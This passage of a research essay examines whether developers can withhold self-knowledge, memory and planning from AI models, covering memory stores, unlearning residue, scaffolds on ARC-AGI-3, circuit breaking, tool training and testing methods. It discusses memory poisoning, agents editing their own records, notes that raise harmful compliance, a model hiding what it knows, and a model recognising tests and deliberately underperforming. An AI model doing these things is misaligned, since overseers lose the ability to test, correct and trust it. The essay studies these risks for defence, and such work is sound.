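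A longer input window doesn't always solve the problem. Claude Sonnet scored 14.0% when given the whole history and 44.7% when given only the retrieved passages. On 188 of 300 questions, it replied that it couldn't find information that was in its input. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the whole history, scoring 70%, compared with 56% with only the retrieved passages.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether notes can preserve lessons from experience. Its agents did a series of tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop and a forum, and then fixed bugs in existing software. The memory started empty. After each task, a language model judged, without seeing the correct answer, whether the agent had succeeded, and the system wrote short notes on what had worked or gone wrong. Before the next task, the software searched for relevant notes and added them to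 the agent's instructions. The comparison agents used the same models but had no memory.

| Test | Model | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about past chats (Wang) | GPT-4o-mini, with search | 2.2% | 47.2% |
| Website tasks (Ouyang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Website tasks (Ouyang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Website tasks (Ouyang and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
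| Software bugs (Ouyang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Software bugs (Ouyang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

The gains on tasks are much smaller because the models could already do many of them without memory. A capable model can find its way around an unfamiliar website, but it can't guess the name of a stranger's playlist. Still, on the website tasks, Flash with memory did slightly better than the stronger Pro without it.

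Notes on failures helped too. On the shopping tasks, Flash scored 39.0% with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both. The notes helped even though the judge was right only 72.7% of the time.

The format of the notes also mattered. With a rival system that saved only successful routines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8%, slightly below its score with no memory. *Memory as Belief* (2026) likewise found that some memory methods did worse than using no memory. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of agents in changing markets, GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but had stored only one note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates four conditions that must all hold: the store preserves the lesson, the agent can reach it, the agent uses it, and using it improves the result. It concludes that current agents can't reliably improve from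 experience over long deployments.

There is less evidence on unfinished plans. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test called MemoryArena, in which later tasks depend on earlier sessions. Agents with active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while those relying on a long input alone completed about 45%. None of these experiments tested whether memory helps a model recognise safety tests or carry out a hidden plan.

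### Copies that remain after removal

External memory also complicates attempts to remove knowledge from a model. Suppose a developer uses unlearning on the billing agent's model to remove information about how its maker tests it. The agent may already have copied some of that information into its progress log. Other software may have summarised the log, indexed it for search and saved an answer based on it. Unlearning changes the model's weights but not these copies, which the next session can reload.

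Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey published in September, call this split forgetting. Removal succeeds in one place while another still reveals the information or leads the agent to act on it. They define everything that a full removal must cover as

Cl(r) = Seed ∪ Desc(Seed) ∪ Restore

For a removal request r, Seed contains the places that hold the information directly. Desc contains everything derived from them, such as summaries, and Restore contains anything that could bring the information back, such as a backup. In the billing example, the developer would have to check that:

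- the model no longer recalls the information without help
- the original files, overlapping excerpts and summaries no longer contain it
- no search of the index returns it, including searches that use different wording
- saved answers don't repeat it
- the agent's plans and learned routines no longer depend on it

The last check is the hardest, because a plan can depend on a fact without stating it. Xu and colleagues suggest replaying the agent's history without the original information and comparing its decisions. They also suggest repeating the tests after later changes, such as rebuilding an index or reconnecting an old copy. If another company holds some of the copies, the developer may only be able to ask that company to delete them.

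In one study in the survey, researchers planted invented secrets in 50 chat histories and then tried to extract them. When they deleted only the original records, the residue score was 0.20 for one model and 0.22 for another, because the summaries still held some of the secrets. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the scores, and purging every layer reduced them to zero. Information can also remain in the model after it is gone from the memory store. In a medical test, researchers changed both the weights and the store, and searches of the store no longer found the deleted items, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly.

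Indirect evidence of a fact is even harder to remove. In *MemCut* (2026), researchers deleted the session in which a user had disclosed a fact, and the assistant then answered fewer questions about it. But 85% to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from hints in other sessions. When the researchers also searched for related records and deleted those, 48% to 86% were still recoverable.

This also qualifies the earlier result on limited memory language models, which keep their facts in a database. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) confirmed that such a model almost never gave a deleted answer without the database. With the database connected, related entries and alternative names let it recover up to 13.6% of the deleted facts.

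Ordinary users face the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI says that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a fact fully, a user may have to check the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps.

### Readable memory compared with memory in weights

Despite these leftovers, text is much easier to control than weights. A person can read, correct or delete a note, but researchers can't yet reliably remove a fact from a trained model. DeChant thinks an agent's private history may be the easiest information to keep from it, since the agent can't recover that history through a web search. But this depends on who controls the store, and any company can build its own by saving transcripts and pasting them into later prompts.

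DeChant proposes that people should be able to read an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. Claude Code comes close to this, because its notes are plain text files that the user can edit. Anthropic's service for managed agents also logs which agent and session wrote each memory, and lets developers return to an earlier version. ChatGPT's memory is harder to inspect, since OpenAI says that the memory summary may leave things out and that the sources listed for a response may not include everything that shaped it.

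His fourth principle is that agents should not edit their own memories, because an agent could then alter the record of what it did. Anthropic's memory tool has commands that allow such edits. Editing has a practical use, since an agent that can't revise its notes would accumulate outdated ones. But an editable record is less useful as evidence unless the company also keeps a log that the agent can't change.

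Reading a complete and accurate set of notes may not be enough to predict how it will affect the model. Zhao and colleagues gave agents notes drawn only from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful requests. Unsafe behaviour increased in all seven models on all three tests. On one test of web agents, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests without notes and 50% with them, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 17% to 23%.

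The researchers then repeated part of the experiment with notes that the agents had collected as they worked. GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% with the notes, but only to 38% with extra instructions of the same length, so the content of the notes was responsible. Most of the notes described how to complete a task, which seems to have made the models more inclined to act than to refuse. A reviewer who read them one by one would probably have found nothing to delete. Including notes about refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

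Stored notes can change an agent's behavior after a developer has finished testing, because the store grows through use and needs no new training run. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), one agent's safety stayed stable as its memory grew, then collapsed at round 60. A test of the model with an empty store, or after only a few rounds, would have missed the collapse.

Notes can also spread between copies of a model. Anthropic lets several agents share a store, so a lesson that one agent records can reach the others when they next read it. Mistakes can spread the same way, as can false information planted by an attacker, which Google Cloud warns about as "memory poisoning". A company can limit which agents may write to a shared store, but each agent that reads it still gets records of past work that it didn't have when its developer tested it.

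Text memory can also end up in a model's weights. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this setting off. Users can delete a stored note, but if a later model has been trained on it, removing any influence it had on that model would require unlearning or a new training run.

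## Can agent software supply the planning a model lacks?

Agent software can supply much of the organisation a long task needs, including the order of the steps, a record of progress and a second attempt after a mistake. This works best when a person has already planned the task and a program can check the results. Otherwise the model has to choose its own subgoals and detect its own mistakes. The largest measured gains come from software that preserves a model's own plans, so they are weak evidence that software would help a model that can't plan.

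### From short steps to a long job

Suppose the company with the billing agent wants to switch to a new payment provider. The model can write any single function well, but this job needs dozens of changes to the software, and many of them depend on earlier ones. A scaffold could manage the job as follows:

1. The software asks the model to split the job into small tasks, or uses a list that a programmer wrote in advance.
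2. It gives the model the next task on the list, along with the relevant files and notes.
3. The model replies with an action, such as an edit to a file. The software carries it out and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished the task.
4. A checker examines the work. It may be a set of automatic tests or another call to the same model.
5. If the work passes, the software ticks off the task and returns to step 2. If it fails, the software sends the model the error and asks it to try again.

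The progress list is a stored note like those in the previous section, so it survives when the software clears a long conversation.

Some scaffolds also delegate tasks to other copies of the model. One copy might search the company's code for every mention of the old provider and return a list of 40 files, without the thousands of lines it read to find them. This keeps the main copy's input short, and several copies can work at once. But they all have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

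Task splitting is a problem for a developer who withholds planning by training a model only on short tasks. The software divides a long job into short tasks, the kind the model was trained to do.

### How errors add up over twenty steps

A model that is fairly reliable on each step can still be very unreliable on a long job. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes a 20-step job about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

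Now suppose the scaffold adds a checker that catches 80% of errors and allows one retry. The chance of getting a step right becomes

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.972

The first term is the chance that the model succeeds at once. The second is the chance that it makes an error, the checker catches it and the retry succeeds. Over 20 steps, the chance of success is now 0.972²⁰, or about 57%. The model's weights haven't changed, but it finishes the job almost five times as often. The extra work is small. The model retries only 8% of steps, so it makes an average of 21.6 attempts instead of 20, and the checker runs once per step.

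The software can also delegate each step to three copies of the model and take the majority answer. Each step again succeeds 97.2% of the time, but the job takes more attempts, 60 in total.

These figures assume that errors are independent of each other, that the checker never rejects correct work, and that any error left after the retry ruins the whole job. They change considerably when one of these assumptions fails:

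| Assumption | One step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 97.2% | 57% |
| The checker also rejects 10% of correct work | 96.3% | 47% |
| A retry succeeds only half the time | 94.0% | 29% |
| Later steps repair half of the remaining errors | 98.6% | 75% |

False alarms do damage because they send correct work back to a model that may get it wrong the second time, but repeated mistakes do more. If the model gets the new provider's refund process wrong, it will probably do so again on the retry, and a checker that uses the same model may make the same mistake. If retries never succeeded, the job's chance of success would be back at 12%, the same as without a checker.

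A model may also produce work that is likely to pass the checker whether or not it meets the user's needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a critical review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, writes that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A checker that catches 80% of ordinary errors would catch a smaller share of the errors in such work.

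Errors that cluster in certain jobs have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with 98% success per step, and half are hard, with 82%. The average is still 90%, but even without a checker the model finishes about 34% of jobs, including two-thirds of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. A developer therefore can't predict a model's success on long jobs from its average success on short steps.

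Checking and retrying also has limits on longer jobs. With 100 steps, a success rate of 97.2% per step gives only a 6% chance of finishing. The calculation also assumes the list of steps is right. If the list leaves out transferring customers' saved cards to the new provider, the switch will fail even if the model completes every listed step correctly.

### What new software does for the same model

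*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. It reviewed published results on tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating extra training data. To compare these techniques, it estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. But the models it covered are now years old. It also included techniques that retrain the model slightly, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost, so it doesn't isolate what software can do for fixed weights.

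Scaffolds later became a standard way to raise benchmark scores. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", referring to software that has a model attempt a problem, check the answer and revise it. The Decoder reported in 2026 that models had largely mastered ARC Prize's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and attributed much of this to scaffolds.

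The clearest recent comparisons use the third test, ARC-AGI-3. Its turn-based puzzle games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, so a score of 70% doesn't mean a model finished 70% of the games. When the test launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

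By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard setup. The difference comes from the scaffold, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls a harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains a fuller comparison for the previous version of the model. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model can keep visible notes of its own choosing as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which means summarising a conversation that has grown too long. ARC Prize ran both setups with the model set to six levels of reasoning effort:

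| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

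The model scored higher and was cheaper to run in the adapted setup at every effort level. With reasoning turned off, it scored 34 points higher in the adapted setup than at maximum effort in the standard one. The difference between low and maximum effort shrank from 45.2 points in the standard setup to 0.6 in the adapted one, partly because scores near 100% leave little room for a difference.

Oddly, the model in the standard setup did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into its notes, which this setup keeps.

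OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48%.

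OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores. The Decoder quotes ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair. But ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra later showed a large gain from the same two changes, so the effect is real. Models from other companies gain too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% in an adapted one, according to Faisal. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at 30.16%, scored 99.95% with Strands' own open-source harness.

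More elaborate software doesn't always help. In the first round of a 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, ARC Prize gave one of its three prizes to an entry whose best run had all of its extra components switched off. The entry used a standard template for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Its author had also found that results on the public games predicted the competition score poorly, which makes it hard to tell which components are useful. In the experiments on unlearned models described earlier, the scaffold added only 1.2 points to a model's recall of famous people when its tools were off, since a loop can do little to help with a single question.

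The size of the gain seems to depend on what the simpler software was missing. Keeping a model's reasoning instead of deleting it can triple the model's score, while adding more layers of software may not raise it at all. The gain also changes as models improve. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the best score from an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% in July to 70.3% in November, so a developer that measures the gain from agent software on one model can't assume the next will gain the same amount.

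### Plans from the software and plans from the model

In both of ARC Prize's setups, the model does the planning. The jump from 62.7% to 98.6% therefore shows that a model that plans well does much worse when the software discards its reasoning, not that software can plan for a model. The winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 competition supports the same conclusion. Faisal describes how Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code.

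GPT-6 Astra had plans to preserve. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In the standard setup, it kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its unfinished plans, using a shorthand it made up for each game. One note listed three changes to a game's moving parts in the order the model meant to make them.

ARC Prize also tested the model in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game, it wrote a route-finding program, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. The model used software to plan, but it wrote that software itself.

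At the other extreme, a person can write the whole plan into the scaffold. For the payment switch, a programmer could tell the software to find every file that mentions the old provider, have the model change one file at a time, and run the tests after each change. A model that can't plan beyond a single edit could complete this job. But the procedure would fail if the task differed from what the programmer expected, for example if the new provider couldn't issue partial refunds until the company had reorganised its accounts.

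A deployer could also ask another company's unrestricted model to write the task list, then give the restricted model one item at a time. Nothing in the restricted model's training would prevent this, and the combined system could plan about as far ahead as the unrestricted model can. A restricted model that can program might also write its own route-finder, as GPT-6 Astra did. That would let it look many moves ahead in a maze, where the rules are simple and fixed, but it would help much less with running a company.

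The safety benefit depends partly on who makes the plan. Carlsmith's argument for short tasks concerns models whose goals extend beyond the current episode. A model that fills in one step of a procedure written by a person contributes to a long project without needing a long-term goal of its own. The software then restores much of the model's usefulness for long jobs while giving it little more opportunity to scheme. The model has more opportunity when it writes a plan, stores it and reads it back later, because it can then continue a plan that no person wrote.

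People can review a stored plan only if they can read it. The notes in ARC Prize's standard setup are visible text, although the shorthand takes some effort to follow. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning preserved in the adapted setup, and OpenAI tries to hide it from customers too. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract the reasoning of its newest models succeeded only 1% of the time, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). A company using the model is therefore least able to check its plans in the setup where the model performed best.

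### What the model still needs in its weights

When nobody has written the plan in advance, the model has to choose subgoals, judge its progress and recover from surprises. Software can help with each of these, but it can't fully replace the model's judgement.

Choosing worthwhile subgoals is a different ability from carrying them out well. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. A scaffold can prompt such a model for a task list, but the list will reflect the model's misunderstanding of the user, even if the model carries out every item perfectly.

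A progress list is useful only if the model ticks off tasks correctly. Automatic tests can do much of this checking for software, but no test can show whether a negotiation with a supplier is going well. TecStudio reports user complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra paused during long tasks to ask strange questions and kept cycling through the same steps. The model also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding agents, despite its higher ARC-AGI-3 score in the standard setup. Unlike most work, ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite endings. A scaffold can count repeated steps and stop the loop, but the model still has to choose a better next step.

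A failed prediction is easy to detect when the prediction is exact, as in the maze game, but it is harder to tell whether the cause is a typing error, a wrong rule or a mistaken view of the whole task. A scaffold written in advance can respond only to the failures its programmer thought of.

A model trained only on short tasks would probably have weak versions of these abilities. Its pretraining text would include project plans, expedition diaries and accounts of failed businesses, so it would know what a plan looks like and how plans go wrong. Short tasks would also give it practice at judging whether a single step had worked. But applying that judgement over hundreds of steps seems to be a skill, and the vintage models' attempts at Python suggest that reading about a skill is a poor substitute for practising it.

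Scores on ARC Prize's tests also suggest that skill on short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones. ARC-AGI-2 consists of separate visual puzzles and, unlike ARC-AGI-3, has no world to explore. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Better software might raise the ARC-AGI-3 scores a great deal, as it apparently did for Claude Opus 5.

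None of these models had planning withheld from it. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their reasoning and continue from summaries, as they do in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol had therefore been trained in the kind of setup that tripled its score. A model without that training might gain much less from the same software, or might use preserved reasoning badly.

To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same pretrained model, one only on tasks that take a few minutes and the other on a mixture that includes tasks lasting a day. They would then give both copies the same long jobs with no scaffold, with a scaffold that preserves the model's own plans, and with a scaffold that supplies a plan written by a person. If the difference in performance disappeared only when a person supplied the plan, the restriction on the model's own planning would still be in place. If it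 also disappeared when the scaffold preserved the model's own plans, training on short tasks would have done little to withhold planning.

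## How can a developer keep a capability withheld after release, and check that it is?

A developer can train a model not to use certain information, train it not to look for that information, or control what reaches it. Training changes the weights, so its effects remain when someone else runs the model, but further training can undo them. Controls on what reaches the model are easier to adjust, but they work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. To check whether a restriction still holds, testers have to compare the restricted model with an unrestricted one, giving both the strongest context they can build, and repeat the comparison when the product changes.

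The experiments below concern biology, famous people and novels, so what follows about self-knowledge, memory and planning is inference.

### Blocking the use of supplied text

Circuit breaking is further training that disrupts how a model processes a chosen subject. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to interpret the text. O'Brien and colleagues added small trainable components to six layers of their models and trained those components to leave the activations unchanged on harmless text but make them orthogonal to the original ones on text about the forbidden biology. Orthogonal means that the new list of numbers points at right angles to the old one, so later layers can no longer interpret it as they did before.

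Filtering leaves a model unable to recall a subject but still able to use text about it in the prompt, whereas circuit breaking impairs that ability too. Models with filtering alone did well on the *Deep Ignorance* open-book test, but filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking failed it. Models trained with a variant of circuit breaking, which disturbs the activations during training to bring out hidden knowledge and train against it, also failed. The damage is deliberate here, but Peng and colleagues found that unlearning can cause similar damage by accident.

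None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested held up against further training combined with supplied text.

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken circuit breaking, which quickly stopped working in tests when models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Models trained on filtered data still lacked the withheld knowledge after the same fine-tuning. These tests only covered answers from memory, but the components added by circuit breaking also stop a model from using withheld information supplied in the prompt, so that protection would probably weaken too. A customer might therefore remove the block unintentionally by fine-tuning a model on company manuals.

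O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information in place of what they had filtered out. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with subtle errors in one version and blatant errors in another, and mixed the results into the last part of pretraining. They found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to pick up on cues in the test questions, and that the separate rewrites didn't teach a coherent false belief. A developer who wanted a model to believe that it was human would have the same difficulty keeping many documents consistent.

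Circuit breaking is poorly suited to withholding self-knowledge, because the forbidden subject would be text about AI models, which includes most system prompts. A model that can't understand a description of its role can't follow it. A developer could target a narrower subject that few customers need, such as how companies monitor their models, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Training the model not to reveal or look for the answer

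Chen and colleagues, who measured how much search tools restore after unlearning, also developed a remedy. Because customers choose their own tools, the protection has to be in the weights. Their training has two stages. The first is ordinary unlearning, such as NPO. The second, called tool training below, puts the unlearned model in a simulated product with search tools and works as follows:

1. The model receives a question about either a forbidden or a permitted subject, and makes four separate attempts at it.
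2. A second language model, acting as judge, reads each attempt in full, including the searches and their results, and scores it.
3. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its unlearned version.

If all four attempts reveal the answer, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to include at least two safe answers, such as "I do not know", in each group of attempts on the famous-people questions. The judge scored attempts as follows:

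| Question | What happens in the attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The model refuses or gives an uninformative answer | +1 |
| Forbidden | The answer is ambiguous but doesn't clearly reveal the fact | +0.3 |
| Forbidden | The model searches for the fact, but nothing exposes it | −0.5 |
| Forbidden | Information about the fact appears somewhere in the attempt | −1 |
| Forbidden | The final answer reveals the fact | −2 |
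| Permitted | The answer is correct and helpful, with tools used sensibly | +1 |
| Permitted | The answer is partly correct or has a small formatting fault | +0.5 |
| Permitted | The answer is unclear | 0 |
| Permitted | The answer is wrong or unsupported, or the tool use is irrelevant | −0.5 |
| Permitted | The model refuses needlessly or invents things | −1 |

The permitted questions discouraged the model from refusing everything. Some covered subjects close to the forbidden ones. Others were among 80 tasks that used unrelated tools, for example to check a calendar or look up a shop order, so that the model wouldn't learn to avoid tools altogether.

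The next table gives the scores with tools before and after tool training. Lower scores are better for forbidden knowledge, and higher scores are better for related knowledge the model should keep.

| Test, model and unlearning method | Forbidden, before | Forbidden, after | Related, before | Related, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B, NPO | 68.6 | 47.5 | 60.6 | 55.8 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B, rejection tuning | 67.5 | 52.2 | 67.8 | 61.7 |
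| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B, DPO | 67.1 | 53.9 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B, gradient ascent | 61.1 | 51.6 | 64.4 | 65.4 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B, NPO | 61.7 | 41.5 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B, NPO | 86.0 | 33.8 | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-3-4B, NPO | 29.8 | 15.8 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-2.5-7B, NPO | 32.9 | 22.4 | 44.1 | 40.5 |

Scores on forbidden knowledge fell in all eight cases, and scores on related knowledge fell in five. With NPO on the 4-billion-parameter model, the score of 47.5 is about ten points below the original model's score from memory. Tools added 22.8 points to the unlearned model's score before tool training and 2.4 points after it.

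The effect carried over to search tools that weren't used in training, with a score of 46.7. It was weaker when a prompt ordered the model to retrieve information before answering, which raised the score to 59.6, compared with 89.9 for the unlearned model under the same order. The score also depended on the choice of judge. Two other judges, which agreed less often with human scorers, produced models that scored 53.1 and 60.0. Training the model on fixed refusals instead took a little over half as long and lowered the score to 59.9.

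These scores measure only what the model writes in its final answer. After tool training, the 4-billion-parameter model still used a tool on 63.6% of the forbidden questions, down from 76.6%, so it often searched and then didn't give the answer. That may satisfy a publisher who doesn't want a product to reproduce a novel, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a model not to know how people test it, because a model that has read the fact can act on it without mentioning it. Worse, the training would reward the model for hiding what it knows about its situation.

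A model may also give a false answer rather than decline to answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the unlearned model with tools correctly answered H. P. Lovecraft when asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*. After tool training, it searched a film database, named Ramsey Campbell, and said that external knowledge confirmed this. None of the scores for forbidden questions penalises a false answer. A developer could add such a penalty, but would still be training the model to withhold information from users.

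Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't close the gap completely. They suggest combining it with limits on the tools and with monitors that detect when an agent is searching for a forbidden subject.

### Controlling what reaches the model

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can decide who gets which information. For example, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a separate database for trusted users. The server connects the database to the model when a trusted user logs in, such as a virologist with a verified account, and keeps it disconnected for everyone else. The developer can withdraw access immediately, without retraining the model. However, this achieves little if the model's ordinary web search can find the same documents, so the restriction has to cover search as well.

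A database supplies facts but little practice, so to provide skills a developer could make two models from one filtered base. The general model would go through ordinary post-training and serve most customers. The specialist would first train on the text that the filter removed, then go through the same post-training and serve only registered users. Millidge's proposal for a closely watched model for alignment research works this way, and the removable modules of Roland and colleagues might do the same with a single model. The developer would have to guard the specialist's weights, and a registered user could still paste its answers into the general model.

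Limits on memory and web access are simpler. The server can delete notes at the end of each project, keep one customer's notes from reaching another's sessions, or let a person approve each note before it is saved. For the web, a list of permitted sites is easier to enforce than a list of forbidden ones. The billing agent from earlier sections needs the payment provider's documentation, but not its own developer's safety reports. A research assistant is harder to restrict this way, because nobody can predict which sites it will need.

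The developer can also shorten the system prompt by leaving out the model's name, the date, the list of related products and the description of automated checks. Each omission has a drawback, such as wrong answers about recent events or a model that believes fake messages from the developer.

Finally, a developer can use classifiers to screen the model's inputs and outputs. To keep knowledge from the model, the developer has to screen retrieved pages, tool results and saved notes, as well as the user's messages, before the model reads them. O'Brien and colleagues expect input classifiers to make attacks on a model much less successful but not to stop all of them. A classifier also has to recognise a forbidden idea in unfamiliar words, as in the canal lock example.

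### Which controls could work for self-knowledge?

Almost any useful prompt gives a model some information about its situation. Even if a developer cut the billing agent's prompt to one sentence asking it to fix a failing test, the agent could still infer from its list of tools that it is software doing a programmer's job. A classifier strict enough to block this information would also block the prompts and tool lists the agent needs to do its work.

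Knowledge of oversight is more realistic to withhold. Few customers need their agent to know how its developer looks for deception, which tests the developer uses or what the developer's monitors can detect. This information is in a limited set of documents, so limiting the agent to permitted sites and filtering the pages it retrieves could keep much of the information out of its context. The developer would also have to remove the information from its own system prompts. It couldn't easily do the same for a customer's files, which might include engineers' comments on an agent's earlier work.

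Several of the controls came from work on misuse, so they are poorly suited to keeping information from the model itself. A database for trusted users doesn't help with this. Screening outputs doesn't remove what the model has already read, though it could alert the developer that the model has worked out more than expected. Separate models are a better fit, because a company can use a specialist model for alignment research and keep it out of ordinary products.

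Memory and planning are easier to limit from the server. The developer can refuse to store notes, end sessions after a fixed number of steps, or require a person to approve each stage of a long job. But a customer can get around these limits by saving transcripts and using its own scaffold. The developer might notice repeated transcripts in the inputs if it looks for them.

### Why open weights remove these controls

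None of the controls on supply apply to someone who downloads the weights, because the databases, account checks, classifiers and session limits are on the developer's servers and aren't part of the download. If the developer publishes a recommended system prompt and a screening program with the model, the user can delete both. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies if it later finds a problem.

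Only restrictions in the weights stay with the model after release, and a user can train those away. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, far more than earlier methods had, but they point out that this isn't many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. The researchers think the main obstacle may be getting good training data, and note that the datasets and tests for their kind of biology cost more than $200,000 to produce. Data would not be such an obstacle to restoring self-knowledge, because anyone can collect research papers, news and documentation about AI models from the web.

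### How to test whether the restriction survives

A useful test compares two models that differ only in whether the capability was withheld, each in three contexts. The first contains only the question and instructions on how to answer. The second is the product as customers use it, with its system prompt, tools, scaffold and several weeks of notes. The third is the strongest context the testers can build in a fixed time to bring the capability back.

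Some invented scores show why all three matter:

| Context | Unrestricted model | Restricted model | Difference | Surviving gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 30 | n/a |
| Normal product | 84 | 70 | 14 | 47% |
| Strongest | 90 | 87 | 3 | 10% |

A developer that tested only the normal product would find almost half of the original difference still in place, but a determined customer could reduce the difference to a tenth of its original size. The restricted model's own score also matters, because 87 may be above the level the developer considered safe.

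To build the strongest context, testers could write a clear briefing on the missing subject, tell the model to search before answering, give it a plan written by a person, or fill its memory with notes from an unrestricted model. For a fair comparison, both models need the same help and the same number of attempts. Testers should also run the scaffold with its tools switched off, as Chen and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the software from that of the information.

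The unrestricted model is the most expensive part of the comparison, since making an unrestricted version of a filtered model requires a second pretraining run. A developer could train a smaller pair of models, one filtered and one unrestricted, and check whether the gap between them changes with size. A removable module would make the comparison much cheaper, because the developer could test the same model with the module on and off.

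The questions should require the model to use the capability. For memory, the model could resume a job from an earlier session. For planning, it could carry out a project with many dependent steps. For self-knowledge, it could predict how a change to its own tools would affect its work.

Testing self-knowledge has two further difficulties. The test questions may teach the model what its developer is looking for, so testers should use separate copies of the model, erase the notes afterwards and keep the records out of future training data. The strongest context also contains what a model would need to recognise the test and deliberately do badly. A low score in that context could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has understood its situation and is hiding this. Checking the model's written reasoning, or comparing its test behaviour with its behaviour in ordinary use, could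 help to distinguish the two.

Xu and colleagues set out a formal standard for claims that information is gone from a system, which testers could adapt to withheld capabilities. In simplified notation, a system passes only if

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε, Q(h) ≥ η and D(h) ≤ κ

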